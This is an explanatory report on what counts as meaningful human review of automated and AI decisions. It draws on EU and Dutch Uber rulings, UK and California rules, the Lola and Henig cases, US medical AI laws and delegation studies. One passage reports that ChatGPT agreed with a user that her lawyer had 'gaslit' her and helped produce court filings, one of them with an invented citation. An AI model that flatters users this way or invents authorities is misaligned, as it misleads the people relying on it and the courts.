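The ruling's scope is less clear when the agent and the reviewer work for the same company. That company has the information it needs to explain the result, so part of the court's reasoning no longer applies. The court also did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores may be following the score blindly, or its staff may have read every file and found that most of those applicants could not afford the loan. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but under Kupor's test the files should show which one occurred.

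#### Uber and Ola: proving that someone was involved

A bank employee who follows a score at least makes a separate lending decision, whereas the human reviewers in the Uber case worked inside the process. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, and two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which covers the case's first stage, reports that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

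The first court accepted that people had been involved, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. The court ruled differently on the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

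Uber lost because it described a procedure but could not show what anyone had done under it. The three drivers did not have to prove that the employees had ignored their files. In a linked ruling, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions, TaxiPoint reports. The court also rejected both companies' argument that trade secrecy justified withholding explanations.

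The Dutch data-protection authority has since fined Uber €824.99 million over separate incidents between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has appealed and that no court has given a final ruling.

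The fine also concerns timing. If software suspends a driver on Friday night, the driver may lose a weekend's income even when an employee corrects the mistake on Monday. A company may have good reasons to stop suspected fraud immediately, but a review on Monday comes too late for a person to judge whether to suspend the driver on Friday.

### The new rules in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then changed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

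The UK regulator, the ICO, explains that phrase in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change that outcome. They should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. These expectations apply to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

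In the draft's first example, a personnel manager examines data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, which counts as meaningful human involvement. In the second, a bank's software sets credit limits instantly, and there is no meaningful involvement because a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Designing the system does not count, because designers do their work long before anyone applies. Some German scholars argued that officials exercise their will when they hand a procedure over to a machine, but that would not be enough under the ICO's approach.

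Under the draft, the ICO does not treat software as making a decision when it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A city's software that compared incomes with a fixed limit for hardship grants might therefore need no reviewer, even though it turned away the applicant with high medical bills. On this point, the British rules match the first view, that someone made the choice when they wrote the rule.

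The guidance is not yet settled. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, and on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked companies for evidence on AI agents by 20 November, to inform a statutory code. Employers have work to do in the meantime, because the ICO spoke to more than 30 of them about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

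California has a shorter definition. Its privacy rules cover automated decisionmaking technology, meaning technology that processes personal information and either replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking. The privacy software company Syrenis reproduces the text. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, which requires a reviewer who:

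- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. Sourcepoint says that businesses using such technology for significant decisions must comply with the specific duties starting 1 January 2027.

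An earlier draft of the rule from the California Privacy Protection Agency also covered output used as "a key factor" in a human's decision. A bank that gave a credit score a lot of weight could have had extra duties even if its staff read every file. The draft was closer to the SCHUFA ruling than the final rule, under which a proper review is enough to avoid those duties however much the score influenced the reviewer.

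### How the definitions differ

All four sets of rules require more than a signature, but they define the reviewer's work differently:

| Element | US hiring memo | EU rulings and guidelines | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | An authorised official able to evaluate the reasoning | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
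| Authority | Makes the determination | Can change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it |
| Evidence | The whole application, including source documents | All relevant data, including other factors | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Timing | Before adopting the result | Before it takes effect, as in the driver's interview | Before applying it, while change is possible | No separate rule |
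| Record | The official's own conclusion and the evidence for it | Enough to show a court real involvement | How the person was involved | None in the definition |

The EU column relies partly on BDK Advokati, which concludes from the Uber ruling that a reviewer needs authority, competence and all relevant data.

The rules on evidence probably make the most difference to the person affected. Suppose an AI system, rather than a fixed rule, recommends refusing the hardship applicant because of her income. A reviewer who checks only the data behind that recommendation will find the data accurate and refuse her. Under California's wording, the reviewer must also analyse any other relevant information, which could include her medical bills if she has mentioned them. The British draft can support either kind of review, depending on what counts as a "relevant" factor.

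Competence and authority may also belong to different people. A junior employee may understand a scoring system perfectly but need permission to overrule it from a manager who doesn't understand it. An organisation that follows the British draft or California's definition needs one person with both competence and authority. For this reason, the American law blog National Law Review expects the work to fall on relatively "high-up" staff.

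None of these rules goes as far as the third view. Without a review, the decision is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, while US agencies may still use the AI if they adopt OMB's safeguards. A good review also does not make every delegation lawful, since other laws may forbid it. A supporter of the third view needs a further argument that independent review is enough by itself.

### Why these rules test the reviewer and wage law tests the worker

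Under the US overtime rules, a consultant exercises independent judgment even if superiors later revise the consultant's plan. Under Kupor's memo, an AI tool's recommendation to reject an applicant need not be the principal basis for the decision. The two rules only seem to conflict, because the first concerns whether the person making a recommendation exercises judgment and the second concerns whether the decision rests mainly on the recommendation.

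Wage law determines what an employer owes the person who did the work. A consultant who compared several ways of reorganising a business still did that work, even if a superior had to approve the result. An AI tool has no claim to overtime, so the government has no similar reason to classify it. The hiring memo and data-protection law deal with the people a decision affects. It matters to those people whether someone who could have decided differently looked at their case.

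The same case can involve both kinds of judgment. In the TEKsystems overtime case, the court examined the recruiters' freedom because they were seeking the overtime. If the company replaced the recruiters with an agent, regulators applying a review standard would examine what the account managers did with the agent's recommendations. An organisation that applied the overtime test to that agent would learn how much judgment it had delegated, but not whether a person had used judgment in reviewing the recommendations.

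### What a real review costs

The third view looks most attractive when checking is quick, but Kupor's standard makes checking slow. Suppose an official needs 12 minutes to assess a job application unaided. With an AI summary, the official still needs 10 minutes to read the whole application and another two to compare it with the summary, so the AI saves nothing except perhaps some typing. If the official reads only the passages the AI cites, the review takes three minutes, but the official will miss anything the AI overlooked.

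Whether the shortcut is safe depends on the result. If the AI reports that an applicant has a year of accounting experience, the official can confirm it by reading the page of her résumé that the AI cites. To confirm a report that she lacks this experience, the official has to read everything, because she may have kept the books for a charity and listed this under volunteering. Approvals are therefore often quicker to review than rejections. An organisation could use short reviews for approvals and full ones for rejections, provided that a wrong approval did little harm to anyone else.

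Review costs more when the reviewer is senior. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and spends 12 minutes on an application costs $6. A manager who earns $90 an hour costs the same after four minutes. If an agent did the clerk's work and the manager spent five minutes reviewing it, each application would cost more than before, even if the agent were free.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review them. In a Dutch class action described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. An employee could hardly review each offer while a passenger waited. Under the third view, Uber would have to stop automating these decisions, even though a driver may lose little from any single offer.

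Supporters can accept that some tasks are not worth delegating if a person must independently review the result, while pointing to others where delegation still saves time. An agent that searches thousands of documents and returns the six relevant ones may save days, even if a person then reads all six carefully. But someone still has to establish that the agent rarely misses a relevant document.

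### A written rationale is weak evidence of a review

An official can meet most of Kupor's paperwork requirements without doing the review. The file needs an independent conclusion and an explanation that cites evidence, and a language model can write both in seconds. If the official asks the model to reword its own reasons and add page references, the result may look exactly like the work of someone who read the application.

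Kupor's standard addresses part of this problem by requiring that the official be someone who would reach the same result from the source documents alone. But no document in the file can establish what the official would have concluded without the AI. Officials who read the AI's answer first may sincerely believe they would have reached the same result, though experiments on how reviewers behave give reasons to doubt that belief.

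Other evidence is harder to produce by accident or for show. The interview with the fourth Uber driver involved a second person, who could have denied that it took place. A reviewer who asks an applicant about a gap in her employment, or corrects a date the AI misread, also leaves evidence of this kind. Computer records are useful mainly for showing that no review took place, because an official who never opened the résumé did not review it. A record that the official opened it does not prove that anyone read it.

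Requiring officials to leave such traces could distort their work. They might ask every applicant a pointless question or change a few results just to look independent. A low rate of changes is also ambiguous, since a careful reviewer will find little to change if the agent is accurate.

### Testing the reviewers by sampling

An organisation can learn more by having a second official decide a random sample of the cases again from the source documents, without seeing the AI's output or the first official's conclusion. This comes close to testing Kupor's claim that the official would have reached the same result without the AI. If the second official often disagrees with the first, the first reviews may be weak, or competent people may differ on these cases. A third official could examine the disagreements to find out which.

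Repeating a sample of decisions takes a manageable amount of time. Suppose an agency rejects 10,000 applicants a year after officials review the AI's recommendations. At 12 minutes per decision, a second official would need 2,000 hours to repeat them all, but only 60 hours to repeat 300. If the second official finds no mistakes in the 300, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its rejections are wrong, assuming the second official would have noticed any mistakes.

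The agency can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches only 6 of 30 false statements inserted into AI summaries, the review catches about 20% of such errors, which provides an estimate of d in the rule for when review is worthwhile. If the reviewer catches all 30, the agency can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. The agency must remove the planted errors before they affect an applicant. Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual.

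Under Kupor's model paperwork, agencies are to revisit a finding that their AI is not high-impact if audits show that reviews are not working as documented. OMB's safeguards would then apply again if the review proved weak. An audit is therefore a much better safeguard than a longer written explanation, but only if the agency does not leave the audit to people who benefit from a favourable finding.

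Good audit results can also tempt organizations to drop the individual reviews and keep only the sample. The ICO rejects this in its draft, because decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. In the agency's case, an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 wrongly rejected applicants a year. On the second view, faster hiring may justify those errors. On the third, a person should have read each of those applications before the agency rejected it, and checking a sample of other people's applications doesn't replace that review.

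## Fourth view: some decisions need a person who can be held to account

People who hold the fourth view want a particular person to make some decisions, and to face consequences for deciding badly. They think the review that the third view demands is not enough for these decisions. An official may read a federal job applicant's whole file before rejecting her, but she may never learn who the official was, and if the rejection was a mistake, the official may never hear about it.

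The fourth view keeps certain decisions with people even if an agent would decide them better, so its supporters have to explain what a person adds. On the harm-based view, by contrast, an agent that makes fewer errors than a claims handler should get more of the handler's work.

### Why it might matter who decides

One argument for this view is that a person should have to answer for certain decisions. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. An agent picks one, and the other dies. His family can sue the hospital, but the hospital can budget for damages. The agent can print out its reasons, but there is no person who made the choice and must now defend it. A doctor who had chosen might have to face the family and a medical board that could take away her licence, and she would know this while choosing.

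Another argument starts from what people owe each other. A defendant may feel that only someone who understands what ten years in prison would mean should impose that sentence. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, similarly believed that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018, *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*). He granted that computers might reach correct decisions in some court cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

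These arguments support different policies. If the doctor only has to be answerable, she can let an agent compare the patients' prospects, as long as she makes the choice and can defend it. If the hospital owes its patients a human decision, the more she relies on the agent, the less the patients get what they are owed. Consent also matters more to the second argument. An insurance customer could let a machine decide her claim, because she can give up something the company owes her, but a defendant cannot release a judge from answering to the public.

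American law already has some of the rules this view needs. Federal agencies must keep arrests and other inherently governmental functions in-house, even when the official has no discretion. *Oakwood* requires an accountable person to have the power to correct the work and something to lose. Professional licensing is a more familiar example, since a professional can lose a licence. But a licensing rule has to define the work it reserves, and two overtime cases from 2015 show how difficult that is.

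### Two lawyers who sorted documents

In a large US lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and law firms hire temporary lawyers to sort through them. Unlike the administrative exemption, the overtime rule for lawyers has no salary requirement and no list of ten factors. It denies overtime to anyone who holds a law licence and is actually practising law. Both cases therefore depended on whether sorting documents counts as practising law.

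David Lola, a lawyer licensed only in California, sorted documents for the law firm Skadden for fifteen months from April 2012, through a staffing agency. He lived and worked in North Carolina, and the case was in Ohio. He earned $25 an hour for 45 to 55 hours a week, with no higher rate after 40 hours. Lola alleged that he looked for search terms the firm had chosen, put documents into categories it had set, and sometimes blacked out passages following its protocols (Pooler, 2015, *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*).

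The trial court dismissed his claim. It held that state law defines the practice of law, that North Carolina's law applied, and that all document review counted as legal practice there. The appeals court agreed on the first two points but not the third. North Carolina's bar had said in an ethics opinion that foreign assistants could review documents but could not exercise independent legal judgment for a client. To the appeals court, this strongly suggested that practising law in the state requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". Lola said he had used none, and at that stage the court had to assume this was true.

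The court added that Lola's complaint, read fairly, described services that a machine could have provided. It noted that both sides had agreed at the hearing that someone who does only tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. According to Simon and colleagues, neither side had mentioned machines in its written arguments. Judge Raymond Lohier raised the subject, asking Skadden's lawyer how checking for search terms could be legal practice if a computer could do it. The lawyer conceded that a computer doing the work would not be practising law, but denied that this described Lola's job.

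The case went back to the trial court and soon settled for $75,000, which Lola was to split with two other workers. Commentators estimated his share at about $7,500 plus a small bonus. No court decided whether his description of the job was accurate.

Five months after the *Lola* ruling, a federal judge in New York decided a similar claim in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan* (Abrams, 2015). William Henig, a New York lawyer, had worked for two months in 2012 at a flat $35 an hour, in a job the judge called "rote". In 297 hours he reviewed 12,938 documents, or about one every 83 seconds. He marked whether each was relevant to the other side's requests and whether it was privileged, meaning that the client could lawfully withhold it.

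Henig said the firm had told him to follow lists of names and terms, and to mark as privileged anything that passed between a lawyer and a client. But this case had reached a later stage, so the judge could look at what Henig had done. He had flagged one document as "key", later explaining that it did not look like something to bury. He had applied a privilege for government deliberations to another, guessing from the organisation that created it. Three times he had questioned whether documents were privileged, for reasons unrelated to any lawyer's name. He had also marked 2,835 documents as not relevant, and his decision was final for most of them because nobody else looked at them. Judge Abrams dismissed the case, ruling that Henig had used legal judgment.

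| | Lola | Henig |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $25 an hour, with no overtime rate | $35 an hour, with no overtime rate |
| Governing law | North Carolina | New York |
| Stage | Motion to dismiss, where the court assumes the worker's claims are true | Summary judgment, where the court examines the evidence |
| Could a machine do the work? | Yes, on the court's reading of his complaint | He did not claim so |
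| Result | The appeals court revived the case, and it settled | The judge dismissed the case |

The stage of the case probably mattered more than the difference in state law. Both courts asked whether the worker had used legal judgment, and in New York the parties had agreed that this was the critical question. If Lola's case had continued, Skadden could have searched his work for a document he had flagged on a hunch. Henig also made a weaker claim than Lola. He argued that his work took a "modicum of human judgment, but no legal judgment", and the judge did not accept the distinction.

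An organisation that classified Henig's job by its instructions would probably have called it routine. The few choices that persuaded Judge Abrams appeared only in the record of Henig's tags. Abrams also reasoned that if Henig could recognise one document that shouldn't be buried, he must have used the same judgment when he left thousands of others untagged.

### The protected work shrinks as machines improve

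When Lola and Henig were sorting documents, most work that a machine could do entirely took no judgment. Software could find a search term, but it could not easily have identified a letter from an angry executive as one that should not be buried. A language model can now read the letter, flag it and explain why. Flagging it still takes judgment, so it would still count as legal practice under a test based on judgment, but not under one based on what machines can do.

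Simon and colleagues anticipated this in 2018. If *Lola* means that work a machine can do is not legal practice, every improvement in machines removes more tasks from the profession. They thought this would encourage innovation, because the profession's rules might no longer cover those tasks. But those rules also protect clients. If a firm gave its privilege review to an agent, the work might no longer carry a lawyer's duties, even though a mistake would hurt the client just as much.

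An organisation that used this test as its delegation threshold would also have to keep redrawing the line.

Simon and colleagues probably read too much into the case when they write that the court "essentially held" that practising law must be something innately human. The court relied on North Carolina's requirement of legal judgment, and its sentence about machines reported a point the parties had conceded. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the ruling did not create a binding precedent that document review falls outside legal practice.

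Their own case for keeping lawyers is partly about ability and partly about accountability. They called judgment the one thing that "computers have yet to be taught", a claim that has become much less convincing. The accountability argument does not depend on it. They argue that without a lawyer who has the knowledge and the duty to test an algorithm's answer, clients may discover an error only after relying on it. They cite COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The company that made it kept its method secret, so judges and lawyers could not find out how it worked. Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed its use, with limits and a warning against relying on it too heavily.

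### Bar regulators keep lawyers answerable

In 2026 several American courts and bar associations took a similar position, letting lawyers use AI widely but not pass on the responsibility. Since June, New York's courts have permitted AI in court filings without requiring lawyers to disclose it, but lawyers must independently ensure that their filings contain no fabricated cases or statutes (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, the New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). By signing a filing, a Florida lawyer now states that they have verified the authorities it cites, including any that AI produced (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*).

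The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* forbids any use of AI that would "diminish or abdicate professional judgment" and makes lawyers fully responsible for the results. For agents, the duty of oversight grows with the system's autonomy, according to a summary in the bar's *Agenda Item 6.3*. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, have a separate guideline for agentic AI and systems with authority to act. A New York City Bar committee wants national rules, arguing that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", as Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports.

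The Florida Bar may go further and reserve whole tasks for lawyers. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A committee was due to vote on the draft in December, with a final vote likely in the spring.

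Florida's draft combines specific bans with a general one. A lawyer can apply the ban on depositions without further analysis, but the general ban on work that calls for judgment raises the same difficulties as the first view. The ban on negotiating is also stricter than the US rules for contractors. A contractor may sell government property within a price range that officials have set, but an agent in Florida apparently could not offer between $8,000 and $10,000 to settle a claim, even if a lawyer had chosen both figures.

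#### When there is no lawyer

These rules work because lawyers can lose their licences. Chatbots have no licence to lose, and many people now use them instead of lawyers. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people who represented themselves.

The case in Kalish's title concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim. According to the insurer, Nippon Life, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case, and ChatGPT agreed with her that he had "gaslit" her. She fired him and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings, one with an invented citation. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence, among other things. Kalish thinks the case would be easy if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help.

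OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and that it lacks the knowledge and intent needed to aid an abuse of the courts. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. A federal court in Illinois had not decided the case by early October 2026. If OpenAI wins on every point, Dela Torre, who knew the least law of anyone in the dispute, may be the only person accountable for the filings.

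The history of licensing can support either side. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a document that an unlicensed agent had signed. It explained that the licensing law protected people from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". If incompetence is the only concern, the reason for the rule disappears once software gives better advice than the average lawyer. But clients may also need someone whom a regulator can discipline, and better software does not meet that need.

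Colorado has chosen to tolerate some of this risk. According to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, the state's regulator of lawyers adopted a policy in September 2025 that gives low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools. Markovich (2026) argues in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* that regulators should control the risk of harm from such tools, because rules on unlicensed practice suit people better than software. Thomson Reuters, which published Markovich's article, sells legal AI.

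### Medical decisions that stay with licensed people

Legislators have set more specific limits for health care. Several US states now require that a person make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment it considers medically unnecessary. Illinois has also reserved much of psychotherapy for people.

| Law | What it reserves for people | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
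| California, Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025 | AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed professional must decide | Help to review requests, using the patient's own clinical history and not only group data |
| Texas, Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Administrative support and fraud detection |
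| Arizona, House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal and use "independent medical judgment" | Make a recommendation, if the director does not rely solely on it |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025 | Therapeutic decisions and therapeutic conversation with clients | Scheduling, billing and record-keeping; drafting treatment plans for a professional to approve |

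The three insurance laws protect patients chiefly against refusals. They resemble Allianz's practice of sending possible rejections to experienced staff, since a wrong refusal may harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. California's law is less clear about approvals. Its ban mentions only denials, delays and changes, but another sentence allows only a licensed professional to determine medical necessity.

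Small differences in the wording of state laws could change how an insurer works. Suppose an agent recommends refusing a back operation, and a doctor reads the file, gives the recommendation some weight and refuses. This seems lawful in Arizona, because the doctor did not rely solely on the agent. In Texas, the insurer would have to argue that the agent did not make the refusal, even partly.

Illinois's law combines the third and fourth views. An AI system may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, but it may not hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, even if a professional reads the full conversation afterwards. The law also bars therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. Each violation of the law can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy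 are exempt. Nevada took a related approach in 2025 by barring companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

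The directive does not define "appropriate levels", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government defended this flexibility on the grounds that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the commander exercises judgment earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic defences and what they may shoot at. If the defences then hit a civilian aircraft, the commander's decision led to the deaths, even though the commander never decided to fire at that aircraft.

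Procedures have to make up for some of this vagueness. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The directive also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

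The Defense Department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress, but Congress has required it to report any changes within 30 days. A company that copied the directive's central phrase into an AI policy would still need to state which decisions a person makes, and when.

### What people say they want to keep

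Lawmakers reserved these decisions partly because they assumed people want a human to make them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each person rated one scenario from each area on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

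Travel scored highest, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health scored 1.95, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. In 31.8% of the mental health answers, people wanted AI to do none of the task, compared with 10.4% for travel. That gives some support to a law like Illinois's. But in the other 68.2% of mental health answers, people wanted at least a little help from AI, and in 10.0% they wanted it to do everything.

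Trust in the agent had the strongest link to these preferences. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with almost half a point more delegation, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. How much the task affected other people's well-being made no clear difference. This poses a problem for the fourth view, because it suggests that people may hold tasks back mainly out of doubt about the agent, which better agents could remove. The survey cannot prove this, since people who like delegating may also be readier to trust. People who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling also wanted less of it, and that reason for keeping a task is unrelated to accountability.

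Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would want the AI to do the task. They conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but people keep control of important decisions. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. But respondents explicitly reserved review, approval or final authority for a person in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers. The researchers also asked this question only of people who wanted some AI involvement, so the answers leave out those most opposed to it.

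The survey's scenarios were hypothetical, and 61.9% of respondents reported a positive attitude toward AI. The larger problem is that respondents were mostly thinking about their own tasks. Someone who would let an agent book a flight may still want a person to decide whether an insurer pays for an operation. Supporters of the fourth view need evidence about decisions like the insurer's, and this survey provides little.

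### Blame without control

Making a person answerable for a decision does not give them control over it. At Allianz, a claims professional is responsible for each Nemo claim, although agents do most of the work. Suppose the fraud agent wrongly clears a series of false claims and the audit agent's summary contains no sign of the error. If the company disciplines the employee who approved the claims, it punishes them for a design that someone else chose. It also has less reason to fix the agents, and customers are no safer.

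Supporters can reply that this misuses their view. Under *Oakwood*'s standard, an employee who cannot correct the agents' work is not accountable for it, regardless of the policy. Responsibility should go to whoever could have prevented the error, such as the manager who decided how long a review may take or the executive who bought the system. New York's rule on court filings is a reasonable model because it requires something a lawyer can do. A lawyer may need an afternoon to check that every cited case exists, but can do it without access to the AI's inner workings.

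If we accept this reply, the executive who bought the system answers for its errors. Nobody then has to decide each claim, and the fourth view is no longer a reason to keep a person at the end of the process. That may be acceptable for a $250 claim, because the company can correct a mistake by paying. It is less satisfying in the intensive-care case, where the executive never considered either patient. The argument from answerability therefore seems strongest where money cannot repair a mistake and a person has the time and information to make the choice.

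### When the human decision is slower or worse

Reserving a decision for a person costs more and may also make it less accurate. Suppose 10,000 patients ask an insurer to pay for treatment they need. If doctors wrongly refuse 4% of these requests and an agent wrongly refuses 2%, leaving the decisions to doctors means 400 wrong refusals instead of 200, and knowing that a person decided may not console the additional 200 patients.

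One reply is to require a human decision only for refusals. The insurer could let the agent approve requests by itself and send the rest to doctors. A patient would then lose a needed treatment only if the agent and the doctor both made a mistake. If their errors were independent, that would happen to 0.08% of patients. The real number would be higher, because they read the same medical records and may both miss the same fact. The insurer would also pay for more unnecessary treatments, since either of them could approve one. Still, this rule can give patients both a human decision and fewer wrong refusals.

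Therapy is a harder case because the Illinois law reserves the service itself for human therapists. Banning chatbot therapy does not provide a therapist to someone who cannot find or afford one. Supporters can point to the exemption for self-help material, and to the danger of a chatbot mishandling a suicidal client when nobody is responsible for the client's care. Whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes depends on how good the chatbots are and how many people would go without help if they couldn't use them, which is the kind of question raised under the second view.

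Legal advice raises the same problem, and Simon and colleagues revive an older proposal to certify legal software. A certifier could test a tool's accuracy and answer for the result, so clients would have some protection without paying a lawyer for each question. Simon and colleagues found little progress towards such a system in 2018.

Organisations could also let people choose between an agent and a person. German taxpayers can already ask for an official on their tax return, and an insurer could offer customers a quick decision from an agent or a slower one from a named employee. Offering a choice fits the argument that people are owed a human decision, because they can give it up if they prefer speed. It does not suit decisions in which other people have a stake. A defendant who expected a lighter sentence from a machine might choose one, but the victim and the public would still have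 reason to want a judge who has to answer for the sentence.

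## Do the tests sort the same tasks the same way?

Whichever of the four views an organisation adopts, its employees still have to apply it. Two department heads may read the same sentence about "real choice" or "serious harm" and hand different tasks to the agent. What the agent may do then depends more on who sorts the tasks than on the written threshold. Two studies from 2026 measured how often people and language models agree when they sort ordinary work tasks, and a long series of US court cases about nurses covers harder tasks.

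### Sorting 23,854 tasks under the overtime rules

In *Measuring Overtime Exemption Status*, Rinz (2026) set out to measure how much American work counts as exempt from overtime pay. No large survey records what workers do in enough detail, so Rinz used O*NET, a US government database that lists short task descriptions for nearly 1,000 occupations. Food service managers, for example, have 28 tasks, including tasting cooked food and resolving service complaints.

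In March 2026 a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified all 23,854 tasks that had appeared in the database since 2008. It worked from the wage statute, the Labor Department's 2019 overtime rule and the department's fact sheets and handbook chapters. For each task, the model was told to assume that a full-time salaried employee in that occupation did the task frequently or as a primary part of the job. It then had to say whether this made the employee more likely to be exempt or non-exempt, name the relevant exemption and briefly explain its reasoning.

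Two research analysts at the bank classified a 1% sample, or about 240 tasks, with the same instructions and documents. They agreed with each other on 80.3% of the tasks. One agreed with the model on 84.6% and the other on 87.2%. All three agreed on 76.1%.

Each task had only two possible answers, so at least two of the three always agreed, and we can work out how often each one disagreed with the other two. The model did so on about 4% of tasks, one analyst on about 11%, and the other on about 8.5%. The model agreed with each analyst more often than they agreed with each other, but that doesn't show it was right, because there was no answer key and all three could have misread the same fact sheet in the same way. The sample is also small, so the 80.3% agreement between the analysts could easily be five points too high or too low.

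An organisation with 1,000 tasks to sort could still expect two people like these to disagree about roughly 200 of them.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who guessed would also agree on many tasks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Suppose each analyst marks 30% of tasks exempt. If they guessed at that rate, both would say "exempt" on 9% of tasks (0.3 × 0.3) and "non-exempt" on 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% by chance. With observed agreement of 80.3%, kappa is then (0.803 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.53, meaning the analysts achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

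The 30% is an assumption, because Rinz reports only raw agreement. If each analyst had marked half the tasks exempt, kappa would be about 0.61.

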